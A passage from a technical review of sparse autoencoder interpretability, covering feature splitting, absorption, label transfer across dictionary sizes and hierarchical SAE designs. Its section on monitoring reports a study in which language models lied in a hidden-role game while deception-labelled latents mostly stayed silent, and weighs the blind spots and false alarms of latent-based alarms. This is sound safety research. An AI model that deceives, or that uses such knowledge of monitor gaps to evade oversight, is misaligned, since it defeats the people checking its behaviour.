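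Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two real models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The latents did best at detecting known concepts when L0 was around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. They also found that the average absolute cosine between decoder directions rises sharply when L0 is too low. The fall from 0.144 to 0.008 among the prefix latents is therefore what one might expect from increasing $k$ alone.

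They caution that their measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. In one Gemma layer, a wide range of values looked about equally good. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so perhaps no single value suits every latent.

### A case where larger dictionaries didn't help

The recovery principle assumes that training finds a sparse dictionary with low error. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, describes SAEs that did not find one. They were trained on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in some versions of the data every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. The SAEs used an L1 penalty and had 128, 256 or 512 latents. Across 200 main training runs and 3,300 faster ones, no SAE recovered all the features, and no latent counted as a merger of two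 features.

The SAEs in the main runs still reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used an average of 75 to 123 active latents for inputs that contained only four to eight features on average. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can rebuild an activation without finding the features in it. In the one setting where the main runs compared 256 and 512 latents, the share of features with a close match rose from 0.1% to 3.6% with the larger dictionary.

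This shows that an L1 penalty may fail to produce the kind of dictionary the theorem requires, even in data made up of atoms. It isn't a counterexample to the recovery principle, which limits the number of active latents to $K$. A TopK SAE with the right $k$ would be a fairer test on the same data.

### Why other studies found no return

Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption tended to rise with dictionary size in SAEs with up to a million latents. It should eventually have fallen if size alone restored broad latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, at many sizes and levels of sparsity, and concluded that tuning size or sparsity wouldn't fix it. Leask and colleagues also used meta-SAEs to break the latents of a large dictionary into shared parts, which shouldn't be possible if those latents were indivisible.

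Sparsity could explain much of this conflict. L0 barely rose as the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues grew. The atomic theory predicts that such a series will produce more and more molecules, which agrees with the meta-SAE evidence that many of those latents are compounds. Absorption also fell as L0 rose, as the theory predicts. It's harder to explain why absorption never disappeared, unless L0 was too low in all the SAEs or no single L0 suited all their latents.

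The amount of training also differed. Karvonen and colleagues trained their larger SAEs on 500 million tokens each, which may have been too few. Peng and colleagues used two billion embeddings, including repeats, and four billion for the largest Gemini dictionary.

The activations also represent different things. An embedding summarizes a complete text, which in the prefix test was a single word. Activations inside a language model also have to help predict the next token, and narrow features may occur with different strengths there. Peng and colleagues suggest testing these activations next. The wording of the tests explains less of the difference in results, because Chanin and colleagues also used prompts that asked for the first letter.

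The studies also measured different things. A latent can have a high F1 score and still miss some words, like the "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short". In the largest Gemini dictionary, the "a" latent misses 5% of "ab" words and 7% of "ap" words. A narrower latent may carry the letter's direction on those words, and an absorption test could check for this.

### An experiment that would decide

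Gemma 2 2B would be a good model for a direct test, because researchers have already used it to measure both absorption and the effect of L0. They would train TopK SAEs on one layer with every combination of several dictionary sizes and several values of $k$, from about 32 to 500. They would use several seeds and give larger dictionaries more training. The most informative SAEs would be the large ones with a small $k$, which are missing from the tests on embeddings.

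If the gaps in the "starts with S" latent close as the dictionary grows, even at $k = 32$, a larger dictionary is enough to restore the broad latent. If the gaps close only when $k$ rises, sparsity is the cause, and a researcher could keep the broad latent in a medium-sized dictionary by letting more latents fire. If the gaps remain at every combination of dictionary size and $k$, the atomic theory is wrong about these activations, or one of its assumptions, such as the one about the strengths of parents and children, doesn't hold for them.

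Training a meta-SAE on the best of these dictionaries would test whether that dictionary's latents are atoms. The meta-SAE for GPT-2 explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A similar figure here, even with the gaps closed, would suggest that broad latents can return while many of the dictionary's other latents are still compounds.

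## Does a label on the coarse latent survive the split?

Suppose a researcher has labelled a latent "legal text" and then moves to a larger dictionary. The old latent may have disappeared, or it may remain but no longer fire on some legal text. People assign the labels, so someone has to decide which of the new latents, if any, the old label describes. The answer depends on how the latent split and what the label is for.

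### Three things a label can mean

The most obvious use of a label is to describe the inputs on which a latent fires, such as legal text. The label's precision is then the share of the latent's firings that are on legal text, and its recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of legal text on which the latent fires. A label can also describe the latent's effect on the model's output, such as making legal terms more likely. Anyone who uses the latent on unfamiliar inputs, like contracts in another language, assumes that both descriptions still hold.

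A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Templeton and colleagues tested precision by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text the label clearly fits. They tested latents' effects on output by fixing them at chosen values. They write that recall was harder to test because it's hard to generate unbiased text about a concept, and because a latent may represent something more specific than its examples suggest. As a basic check, they gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge latent was the most active one each time, but this was an easy case because the sentence names the bridge.

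Another latent in the study, labelled "code error", fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose. When the team fixed it at a high value, Claude produced an error message for code that had no bug. These results are good evidence that the latent responds specifically to code errors and affects the model's output. But the team suspects that many other latents represent particular kinds of error, so it doesn't claim that this one fires on every code error. That property, recall, is also the one a split is most likely to reduce.

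### How automated labels are written and scored

The usual scoring methods test recall poorly. Karvonen and colleagues use a language model to write labels and a second call to test them, as described in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). For each latent, the procedure collects 12 passages with the strongest activations, 7 with weaker ones and 10 chosen at random. The model writes a label from 10 of the strongest passages and 5 of the weaker ones. It then receives the label and the remaining 14 passages in random order, and lists those on which it predicts the latent will fire. The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly.

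If the latent doesn't fire on any of the random passages, the possible scores include these:

| The model's answer | Correct out of 14 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all four passages on which the latent fires | 14 | 1.00 |
| Lists the two strongest but neither of the weaker ones | 12 | 0.86 |
| Lists nothing | 10 | 0.71 |

A label that fits only the strongest activations can therefore score 0.86. Missed cases affect the score even less, because a legal passage on which the "legal text" latent fails to fire can count against the label only if it is among the ten random passages. If a concept appears in one passage in 1,000, the ten have only about a 1% chance of including it, so a label can score almost as well when its latent misses half the concept as when it misses none.

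Some researchers sample weak activations more thoroughly. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the labeling model receives 40 passages, four from each of ten levels of activation, and the test passages also cover all ten levels. By contrast, *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests labels only on activations from the upper half. It uses two common tests. In detection, a model predicts whether a label fits a whole passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the latent fires.

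*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without using labels. A language model is given four passages on which a latent fires at a similar strength and one on which it doesn't fire, and has to pick the odd one out. A badly written label therefore can't count against the latent. But like the other tests, this one starts from passages on which the latent fires, so it can easily miss a gap such as the one at "short".

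### The Golden Gate Bridge latent at low strength

Strong activations can also be misleading about what a latent usually responds to. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, notes by an interpretability researcher, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" for this reason. By Anthropic's ratings, the text at the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The author estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the activations.

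One commenter replied that activations should count in proportion to their strength, because removing weak ones does less harm to the model's predictions. Suppose a latent fires at strength 10 on a tenth of its tokens, all of them about the bridge, and at 0.5 on the rest, which are about other things. The bridge label fits 10% of the tokens but 69% of the total activation.

Templeton and colleagues also put more weight on strong activations, and they note that setting very weak ones to zero can improve precision with little harm to the reconstruction. That's reasonable for learning the latent's main effect, but the 10% matters more to someone who wants an alarm to go off whenever the latent fires.

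### Better scores, worse coverage

In the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained, labels scored better as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, even though absorption got worse. The average score can rise while a broad latent's recall falls, because a narrower latent fires on passages that resemble one another more closely, which makes it easier to describe and its firing easier to predict. When the "starts with S" latent stops firing on "short", its remaining cases all start with S, so its label still fits them. The new latent for "short" is also very easy to label.

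Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested recall without relying on labels. For each latent, they showed a language model 15 passages on which the latent fires and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 82 of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 fired on half the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

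The new passages might have been poor imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing the source of each passage. Of the 62 passages on which the latents had failed to fire, the raters called 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages on which the latents did fire. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the latents rather than from poor imitations.

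Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, both in Gemma Scope and in seven kinds of SAE from Karvonen and colleagues' collection. A clean split wouldn't cause this. If "legal text" splits cleanly into "case citations" and "contract clauses", the "case citations" latent is tested on new case citations and should fire on all of them. Lower sensitivity means latents miss cases even of their own narrower concepts, as we would expect from absorption.

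But the size of the decline is uncertain. The researchers left out latents that fired too rarely or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51% of latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million, so the remaining latents may not be comparable between the two sizes. The researchers also didn't follow individual labels from one dictionary to another.

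### Four possible outcomes

When someone does try to carry a label over to a larger dictionary, there are four main possibilities.

| What happens to the label | Example | What it describes in the larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| It passes to a family | "Base64", now divided between latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII | The three latents together |
| It stays on a broad latent with gaps | "Starts with 'a'", whose latent now misses most words in "ab" | Part of the concept |
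| It was too broad, and a fine latent corrects it | "'The' before a mathematical noun", when the text is about machine learning | Less than the fine latent's own label, which also specifies the subject |
| It named a mixture | "Transform" | No single latent or coherent family |

The first two can occur together, as they do for the letter "a" in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In the 512-latent dictionary, one broad latent fires on an average of 96% of words across four prefixes. The 2,048-latent dictionary still has a broad latent, but narrow latents fire on most of the words it misses.

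| Prefix | Recall of the broad latent | Recall of the narrow latent | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| ab | 0.236 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| ap | 0.339 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| as | 0.388 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Average | 0.49 | | 0.89 |

The label "starts with 'a'" survives fairly well for the four latents together, but not for the broad latent alone, although that latent seems to match it best. If the researcher leaves the label on the broad latent, its recall falls from 0.96 to 0.49. If the label applies to all four latents, and a word counts as covered when any of them fires, coverage is at least 0.886, the unrounded average of the last column. Coverage could be higher because the broad latent may fire on some words that the narrow ones miss.

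The recalls of the two latents for "ab" add up to 1.109, so both must fire on at least 10.9% of "ab" words. The overlap is at least 23% for "ap" and at least 17% for "as". The gaps in the broad latent's firing therefore do not exactly match the words on which a narrow latent fires.

The averages also give each prefix equal weight, though few English words start with "ah". Without that prefix, the broad latent's average is 0.32, while the family's is at least 0.85.

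Adding a latent to a group can never lower the group's coverage, and a group that contained the whole dictionary would cover every concept perfectly, so high coverage alone doesn't justify calling a group a family. The researcher also has to check how often the group fires on words that don't start with "a". The narrow latents almost never fire on each other's prefixes, which is encouraging, but they could still fire on words that start with other letters. The team also found these latents by using words whose prefixes it knew, while someone who had only the label would have to find the family first.

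The third possibility, a label that was too broad, is the most favourable, because the larger dictionary gives a more accurate description. Labels often seem to be too broad. Tian and colleagues found that when they added an automated label to the example passages they gave the language model, the new passages it wrote were less likely to make the latent fire. After looking at samples, they concluded that some labels were too general.

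The "transform" latent mixes mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Its successors in the largest dictionary, including one for change in general, don't form a useful family because they mostly just share a word. Grouping them would also add cases the original never covered, since many passages that activate the "change" latent don't activate the "transform" latent at all. The researcher should drop the old label and write new ones for the successors.

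### Does the latent still do the same thing?

A label's description of output can become wrong after a split even when the family covers the same text as before. The coarse latent for "the" in mathematics makes words such as "denominator" more likely, while the finer latent for "the" in machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The family still makes technical nouns more likely, but the coarse latent is a poor guide to which nouns will follow "the" in a machine-learning paper. Likewise, the label "base64" suggests that any base64 character may come next, which is wrong for the digit latent.

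Conversely, a latent can affect output in a way its label doesn't suggest. Chanin and colleagues showed that the model relies on the latent for "short" to name that word's first letter, but few people would include this latent in a list of latents about spelling.

This matters for anyone who wants to remove a concept from a model's processing, because they must find every latent that contributes to it. Karvonen and colleagues test this with a classifier that relies on a concept it shouldn't use. For example, a classifier meant to identify a person's profession has learned from biased training data to use gender as well. They zero out a fixed number of the latents most relevant to gender and measure how much the classifier improves at identifying professions.

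For most kinds of SAE, removing 20 latents worked less well as the dictionary grew. This may be because a larger dictionary spreads gender over more latents, so more of the concept is left in place. The pattern remained when the researchers varied the number of latents removed, which is evidence against the explanation that 20 latents are just a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suggest that splitting or absorption is responsible, though they didn't trace which latents the concept had moved to.

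Steering, or fixing a latent at a chosen value, is a weaker test of whether a label covers a whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that strengthening a few latents can change a model's behavior even when many others represent the same concept. Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was strengthened, which shows that the latent has the expected effect but doesn't rule out other latents with the same effect.

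### Unfamiliar inputs

Tests of SAE latents on unfamiliar inputs have had mostly discouraging results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary ones built directly on the model's activations. Both kinds were trained on familiar data and tested on eight altered datasets, including some in a different language and others with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The ordinary classifiers generally did better. The SAE had 131,000 latents, but the comparison doesn't include a smaller dictionary, so it can't show whether splitting contributed to the SAE classifiers' weaker results.

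*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looks for latents that detect whether a question can be answered. Most of the latents that did best on the original data did not do well on new data. A few did, and on one new dataset they matched a classifier built on the activations. Two latents can therefore fit the same label equally well on the original data but behave differently on new data, so a researcher can't choose between them using the original data alone.

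New combinations of familiar concepts may be part of the problem. In experiments from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data paired concept A with B and B with C, while the test data paired A with C. The SAEs failed to recover the underlying concepts, but sparse coding, which searches for the best set of latents for each input instead of relying on a trained encoder, succeeded. The paper finds that classifiers built directly on the activations can also fail on new combinations when there are more concepts than dimensions.

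This failure would be especially likely after the merging described earlier. If a dictionary has latents for "blue square" and "red circle" but none for "blue", a researcher might label the "blue square" latent "blue" because it is the best match. The label would work for blue squares but fail for a blue circle.

A latent can also seem reliable on new data only because it rarely fires. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* points out that such a latent may raise few false alarms while missing much of the concept it should detect. The same paper finds that latents can detect a concept that was absent from the training data but cover only part of it. On the Imagenette photographs, a classifier trained on the original activations reached an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combination of latents reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU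 one. The classifier had more help from labelled examples, so the comparison wasn't equal, but it shows that the activations contained information that the latents didn't make easy to use.

None of these studies tests a label before and after a split, and no other study seems to. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) lists the stability of the link between latents and labels as future work.

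A family and a broad latent will probably fail in different places. In the earlier example, latents for case citations and contract clauses covered 920 of 1,000 tokens of legal text. If half the legal tokens in a new collection came from statutes, on which neither latent fires, the family's coverage would fall from 92% to 46%. A surviving "legal text" latent might still fire on the statutes, because absorption requires a narrow latent that fires in its place. Its gaps should mostly be in kinds of text common enough to have their own latents.

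If that's right, the family would do better on familiar cases and the broad latent on unusual ones, so using both would be best. A direct test would label a coarse latent, find its successors in a larger dictionary, and measure the recall of each on familiar and unfamiliar text. The test would need several random seeds, because changing only the seed can replace many of the fine latents.

### A monitor for deception

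Relying on a single label is most worrying when the latent is used as an alarm. Suppose a developer finds a latent labelled "deception" and has a person review the model's output whenever the latent fires. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes latents unreliable for this purpose, because the developer needs to know that the latent fires on all deceptive behaviour, not just on most of the examples someone looked at.

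In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave language models the transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one side and the other players ask which side it's on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma 2, latents with automated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly didn't fire during the lies. Of the latents expected to fire, only the one labelled "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably.

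The researchers also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by raising or lowering more than 100 latents with labels related to deception. None of these changes prevented the lies. Adjusting a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method itself worked.

These results are preliminary, with only 2 to 30 trials per model, and they don't show that splitting caused the failure. The labels may have been wrong, or the latents may represent deception as a subject, so that they fire on a story about a betrayal but not when the model itself lies. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about their own latents for lying and power-seeking, since a model can know about lies without telling them.

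DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with a scenario about insider trading. When they ignored the labels and looked at all the latents together, activations for prompts that led the model to trade clustered separately from those for prompts it refused. But the latents that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". These latents may distinguish kinds of prompt, or the form of the answer, rather than honest and dishonest intentions.

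A developer who switches to a larger dictionary may also have trouble finding the latents they used as alarms in the old one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares 22 safety-related labels from Anthropic's 1-million-latent dictionary with the labels published for its largest dictionary. The author found a related label for only seven. "Betrayal, double-crossing, and friends turning on each other", for example, had no match. One commenter objected that Anthropic's published lists weren't complete and that a proper search would probably find some of the missing labels. The author compared only the wording of labels, so even the seven matches don't show that the latents fire on the same text.

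Using a family of latents instead of one would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a model produces a million passages, 100 of them deceptive. Suppose also that each latent fires wrongly on one honest passage in 1,000, independently of the others, and that the recalls are the same as in the letter "a" example.

| Monitor | Deceptive passages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
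| One broad latent, recall 0.49 | 49 | About 1,000 |
| Family of 20 latents, recall 0.89 | 89 | About 20,000 |

Setting a minimum strength would reduce false alarms in either case but miss more of the deceptive passages. The commenter makes the same point about shutting down an AI whenever its "code error" latent fires. A family therefore works better as a low-compute first check, followed by a more accurate one, than as an alarm that stops the system.

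### Grouping latents by hand

People who study circuits, the chains of steps by which a model reaches an answer, must also choose between a single latent and a family. If each step involves dozens of narrow latents, a diagram of the circuit becomes unreadable. Chanin and colleagues note that absorption makes this worse, because describing what the model does may take many more latents than expected. In its 2025 work on circuit tracing, Anthropic addressed the problem by grouping related latents by hand and treating each group as one unit.

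Grouping latents is sensible when the split is clean. The two latents for lower-case and capital "L" can share one box in a diagram of how a model spells, and "starts with L" is an accurate label for that box. But people who group latents by their labels or strongest examples will tend to miss the ones that absorbed part of the concept. They would put the "starts with S" latent in a spelling group and leave out the latent for "short", so for that word the diagram would show the model finding the first letter without any latent for it.

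A group also has to suit the task. The latent for "short" belongs with the letter S when the model is asked how a word is spelled, and with "brief" or "tall" when it's asked about length, so no single grouping of the dictionary would be right for both tasks.

The best check on a group is to set all its latents to zero and see whether the effect disappears. If the model still gives the right letter, either the group is missing some latents or the model can also find the letter in another way. The researcher should then remove latents from the group one at a time to see which ones aren't needed, and repeat the whole test on words that weren't used to choose the group.

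## Can one dictionary be trained to keep both broad and narrow latents?

Researchers would have less need to group latents by hand if a large dictionary kept its broad latents alongside the narrow ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* suggests that an ordinary SAE could do this if it were large enough and enough latents could fire. Other researchers have changed the training so that broad latents survive at the dictionary sizes people already use. The best-known example is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Noa Nabeshima introduced in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested it on Gemma 2 2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

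### Nested dictionaries

The latents of an ordinary SAE have no particular order. A Matryoshka SAE puts them in order and sets several cut-off points. The latents before a cut-off form a prefix, and each prefix has to reconstruct the activation without help from the later latents. For cut-offs $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full dictionary size, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big\|\,x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

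The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, is a standard addition that helps revive dead latents. All the prefixes share one encoder, so a latent has the same activation value in every reconstruction that includes it.

For Gemma, Bussmann and colleagues used cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute to only one. A BatchTopK rule chooses the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, so the prefixes have no separate sparsity limits.

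Nabeshima's original version draws the prefix cut-offs at random. Each training step uses ten prefixes, one of which is always the whole dictionary. The latents that contribute most to the reconstruction move to the front of the dictionary, so they appear in more prefixes. Fixed cut-offs worked slightly better on Gemma.

### Why the early latents stay broad

Nabeshima studied a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent often doesn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which have their own latents.

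Suppose "Lily" and "Sue" each make up 20% of female words. Every female word contains a "female" direction of length one, and each of the two names adds its own perpendicular direction, also of length one. The dictionary has three latents and two prefixes, one with only the first latent and one with all three.

| Latent 1 fires on | "Lily" is represented by | Average active latents | Error of latent 1 alone | Error of all three |
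|---|---|---|---|---|
| All female words | Latent 1 plus a latent for what is specific to "Lily" | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Female words except "Lily" and "Sue" | One latent that includes the "female" direction | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Lily" only | Latent 1, which includes the "female" direction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on sparsity and the last column, so it favours the second or third row. The Matryoshka loss also includes the error of latent 1 alone. If latent 1 doesn't fire on "Lily", that error is the activation's full squared length, 2. If it fires, only the part specific to "Lily" is missing, and the error is 1. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.4$, the second row would lower the sparsity penalty by about 0.09 but raise the error by 0.4.

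An even better solution turns latent 1 about 18° towards the average of "Lily" and "Sue". The error using latent 1 alone falls from 0.40 to 0.31, while the error using all three latents rises from 0 to only about 0.05. Latent 1 still fires on every female word, but its direction is no longer purely "female", and it fires about 22% more strongly on the two names than on other female words. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in a toy model with known features, parent latents fired slightly more strongly when a child was present, and lists this as an open question. The turn in latent 1's direction may explain it. Nesting therefore seems to preserve the set of inputs a broad latent fires on better than it preserves the meaning of the latent's direction.

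If a parent and its child are close together in the order, a random cut-off rarely falls between them, and Nabeshima suspects that the child can then still absorb the parent. Fixed cut-offs don't protect a parent and child in the same group from each other, because every prefix contains either both or neither.

### What nesting gains and costs

Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, both with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. On the first-letter test, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary SAE, and needed one latent per letter instead of about three. However, its reconstructions explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

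The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing a chosen concept without disturbing others, and its labels predicted when latents would fire about as well as the ordinary SAE's did. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, its scores improved or held steady on almost every test, while other kinds of SAE often got worse. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions and 55% in the ordinary SAE's, so the Matryoshka latents have less in common with one another, though still a good deal.

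Part of the drop in reconstruction quality comes from comparing SAEs at the same L0. Absorption lets an SAE use fewer active latents, so an SAE without it has fewer left for everything else. Nabeshima found that a Matryoshka SAE often reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size.

The trade-off can be adjusted. With three prefixes instead of five, reconstruction improved and absorption got worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but reconstruction and label scores fell. Giving more weight to the larger prefixes also brought the SAE closer to an ordinary one.

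Nesting also changes which latents fire most. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an average of 32 active, the first 2,304 latents, about 6% of the dictionary, accounted for 22 of the 32. In effect, the large dictionary contains a small one that accounts for most of the activity, so it makes sense that the large one keeps the broad latents typical of small dictionaries.

The results were less encouraging in a model trained only on chess, where researchers can compare latents with the actual position on the board. The Matryoshka SAE did about as well as other kinds of SAE at a low L0 and somewhat worse at a high L0. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions. But it is a rare test in which the correct answers are known and nobody designed the features to form parent-child hierarchies.

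### Hierarchical SAEs and matching pursuit

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which broad latent a narrow one belongs to. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built such links into their hierarchical SAE. Grandien and colleagues describe it as a high-level SAE combined with lower-level "expert" SAEs that handle the details. Each narrow latent has at most one parent, so a latent for *Vertigo* could come under films or under San Francisco but not both. A similarly named method, the HSAE of Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), trains several levels together and links each latent to at most one parent in the level above.

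Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder scores every latent at once on the same activation. Their matching-pursuit SAE chooses the latent that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and scores the latents again on what remains. For the activation (3, 4, 2) in the earlier worked example, it would first choose the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), leaving (0, 0, 2), and then choose (0, 0, 1). Nothing is left along the first direction, so the SAE chooses the second latent only for what it adds. If the broad latent is chosen first, the next one should therefore represent the detail.

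The matching-pursuit SAE worked on artificial hierarchical data that a Matryoshka SAE couldn't fully reconstruct. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on GPT-2 small, where it reconstructed activations best but did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on both splitting and absorption. Its latents were also harder to interpret. One reason may be the order in which it selects latents. On "Lily", the pure "female" direction scores 1, while a direction that combines "female" and "Lily" scores 1.41. Matching pursuit would select the combined latent first, which would leave nothing for the broad one to reconstruct.

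### Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues propose a stricter design, the Tree SAE, which assigns each latent below the top level to a parent at a higher level, or to an imaginary root if it has none. If the parent is inactive, the SAE sets the child's activation to zero. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors level by level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

The rule makes hard absorption impossible between a child and its assigned parent, but it also means that the children of a rarely active parent can seldom fire, and many of them die during training. To reduce this, the researchers regularly move dead latents to parents that leave a lot of error to correct. Halfway through training, they release the remaining dead latents from their parents. They still list a high number of dead latents as the method's main weakness.

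Cao and colleagues also give a new example of latents that fire together without being related in meaning. In one Tree SAE, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" fires weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fires. They therefore require more than firing together. They train a probe to detect when the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be similar to the probe's direction. The political latent fails this test as a child of the "today" latent, because the "today" latent contributes almost nothing to its meaning.

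On GPT-2 small, more pairs passed both conditions in Tree SAEs than in the other SAEs tested. The Tree SAE loss encourages this kind of alignment, so the test favors them. With about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, but reconstructed activations better.

Tree SAEs clearly outperform Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption at about 6,000 latents, but this lead largely disappears at 49,000. Tree SAEs still find more valid pairs at the larger size. The researchers also raised L0 from 8 to 64 over the same range, so the lead may have shrunk because the dictionaries were larger or because more latents could fire at once.

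### Latents with several parents

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow a latent to have any number of parents, including none. Their adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) accepts a set of parents for a latent only if the set passes four tests:

- All the parents fire on most of the inputs where the child fires.
- Their combined contribution to the reconstruction resembles the child's.
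- The child reduces the error further when it is added to its parents.
- The set fits better than any of its subsets and than other sets of the same size.

Training then uses these links to undo absorption. With one parent, the child's decoder direction can be written as $d_c = \delta\,d_p + r$, where $\delta$ is the amount of the parent's direction in it and $r$ is the rest. The two latents' joint contribution can then be rearranged without changing the reconstruction:

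$$f_c\,d_c + f_p\,d_p = f_c\,r + (f_p + \delta f_c)\,d_p$$

Suppose the "Lily" latent has absorbed "female", so it fires at 1.41 with a $\delta$ of 0.71 while the "female" latent does not fire. After the change, the "female" latent fires at 1 and the "Lily" latent keeps only the part specific to "Lily". The method rebuilds the whole graph after each round of changes and stops once the graph is nearly stable.

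The first test misses any parent that never fires when its child does, so the repair can't undo the most complete cases of absorption. That may be why a single round of repair on an ordinary SAE reduced the share of fully absorbed words only from 39% to 28%.

Shen and colleagues compared their method with others on Gemma 2 2B, using 30,720 latents. They tested whether each link held on new text and whether the child added anything to its parents. They also had a language model judge whether each link was sensible, without telling it which method had produced the link.

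| SAE | Absorption | Variance explained | Single-parent links judged sensible | All links that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with links added afterwards | 51.4% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, with links added afterwards | 12.7% | 68.0% | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| HSAE | 10.2% | 66.5% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 66.3% | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2% | 67.0% | 76.9% | 69.6% |

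Tree SAE has the least absorption but the worst links, so a dictionary can have little absorption even when its recorded hierarchy makes little sense. Shen and colleagues give less weight to its absorption score because its L0 was about 41 rather than 50. But Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at a lower L0, so this difference would have made Tree SAE's score worse.

The last column favours AG-SAE, whose training selects links by criteria similar to two of the three tests. The language model's judgements are more independent of that training, and by that measure the ordinary SAE comes close to AG-SAE. The ordinary SAE's links came from a search through the same range of possible graphs as AG-SAE's, whereas the Matryoshka links came from a simpler measure of latents firing together. The quality of the links may therefore depend more on how researchers search for them than on how they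 train the SAE.

AG-SAE left 65% of its latents without links, and about 24% of the latents with parents had more than one. In one example, a latent for appellants in court cases has three parents, which fire on appeals, on forms of the word "appeal" and on parties to a lawsuit. When all three parents fire, the child fires 98.7% of the time. A latent for "blue square" would also usually fire when the latents for "blue" and "square" both fired, so some latents with several parents may represent combinations of their parents' concepts rather than specialised concepts. The appellant latent reduces the reconstruction error left by its parents, but only by about 6% of the activation's squared length.

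Zeroing out the main latent for a first letter also affected the model's answer more in AG-SAE than in an ordinary SAE (3.9 points versus 3.2). We would expect this if the main latent had recovered what narrower latents had absorbed, but it isn't evidence that the links themselves are correct.

### Keeping the dictionary flat

Jin and colleagues don't build a hierarchy at all. To discourage splitting, C²R adds a penalty that covers a whole batch of inputs instead of one input at a time. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activation values over the batch, and let $j(i)$ be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to its own. If $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero, the loss for a dictionary of $m$ latents is

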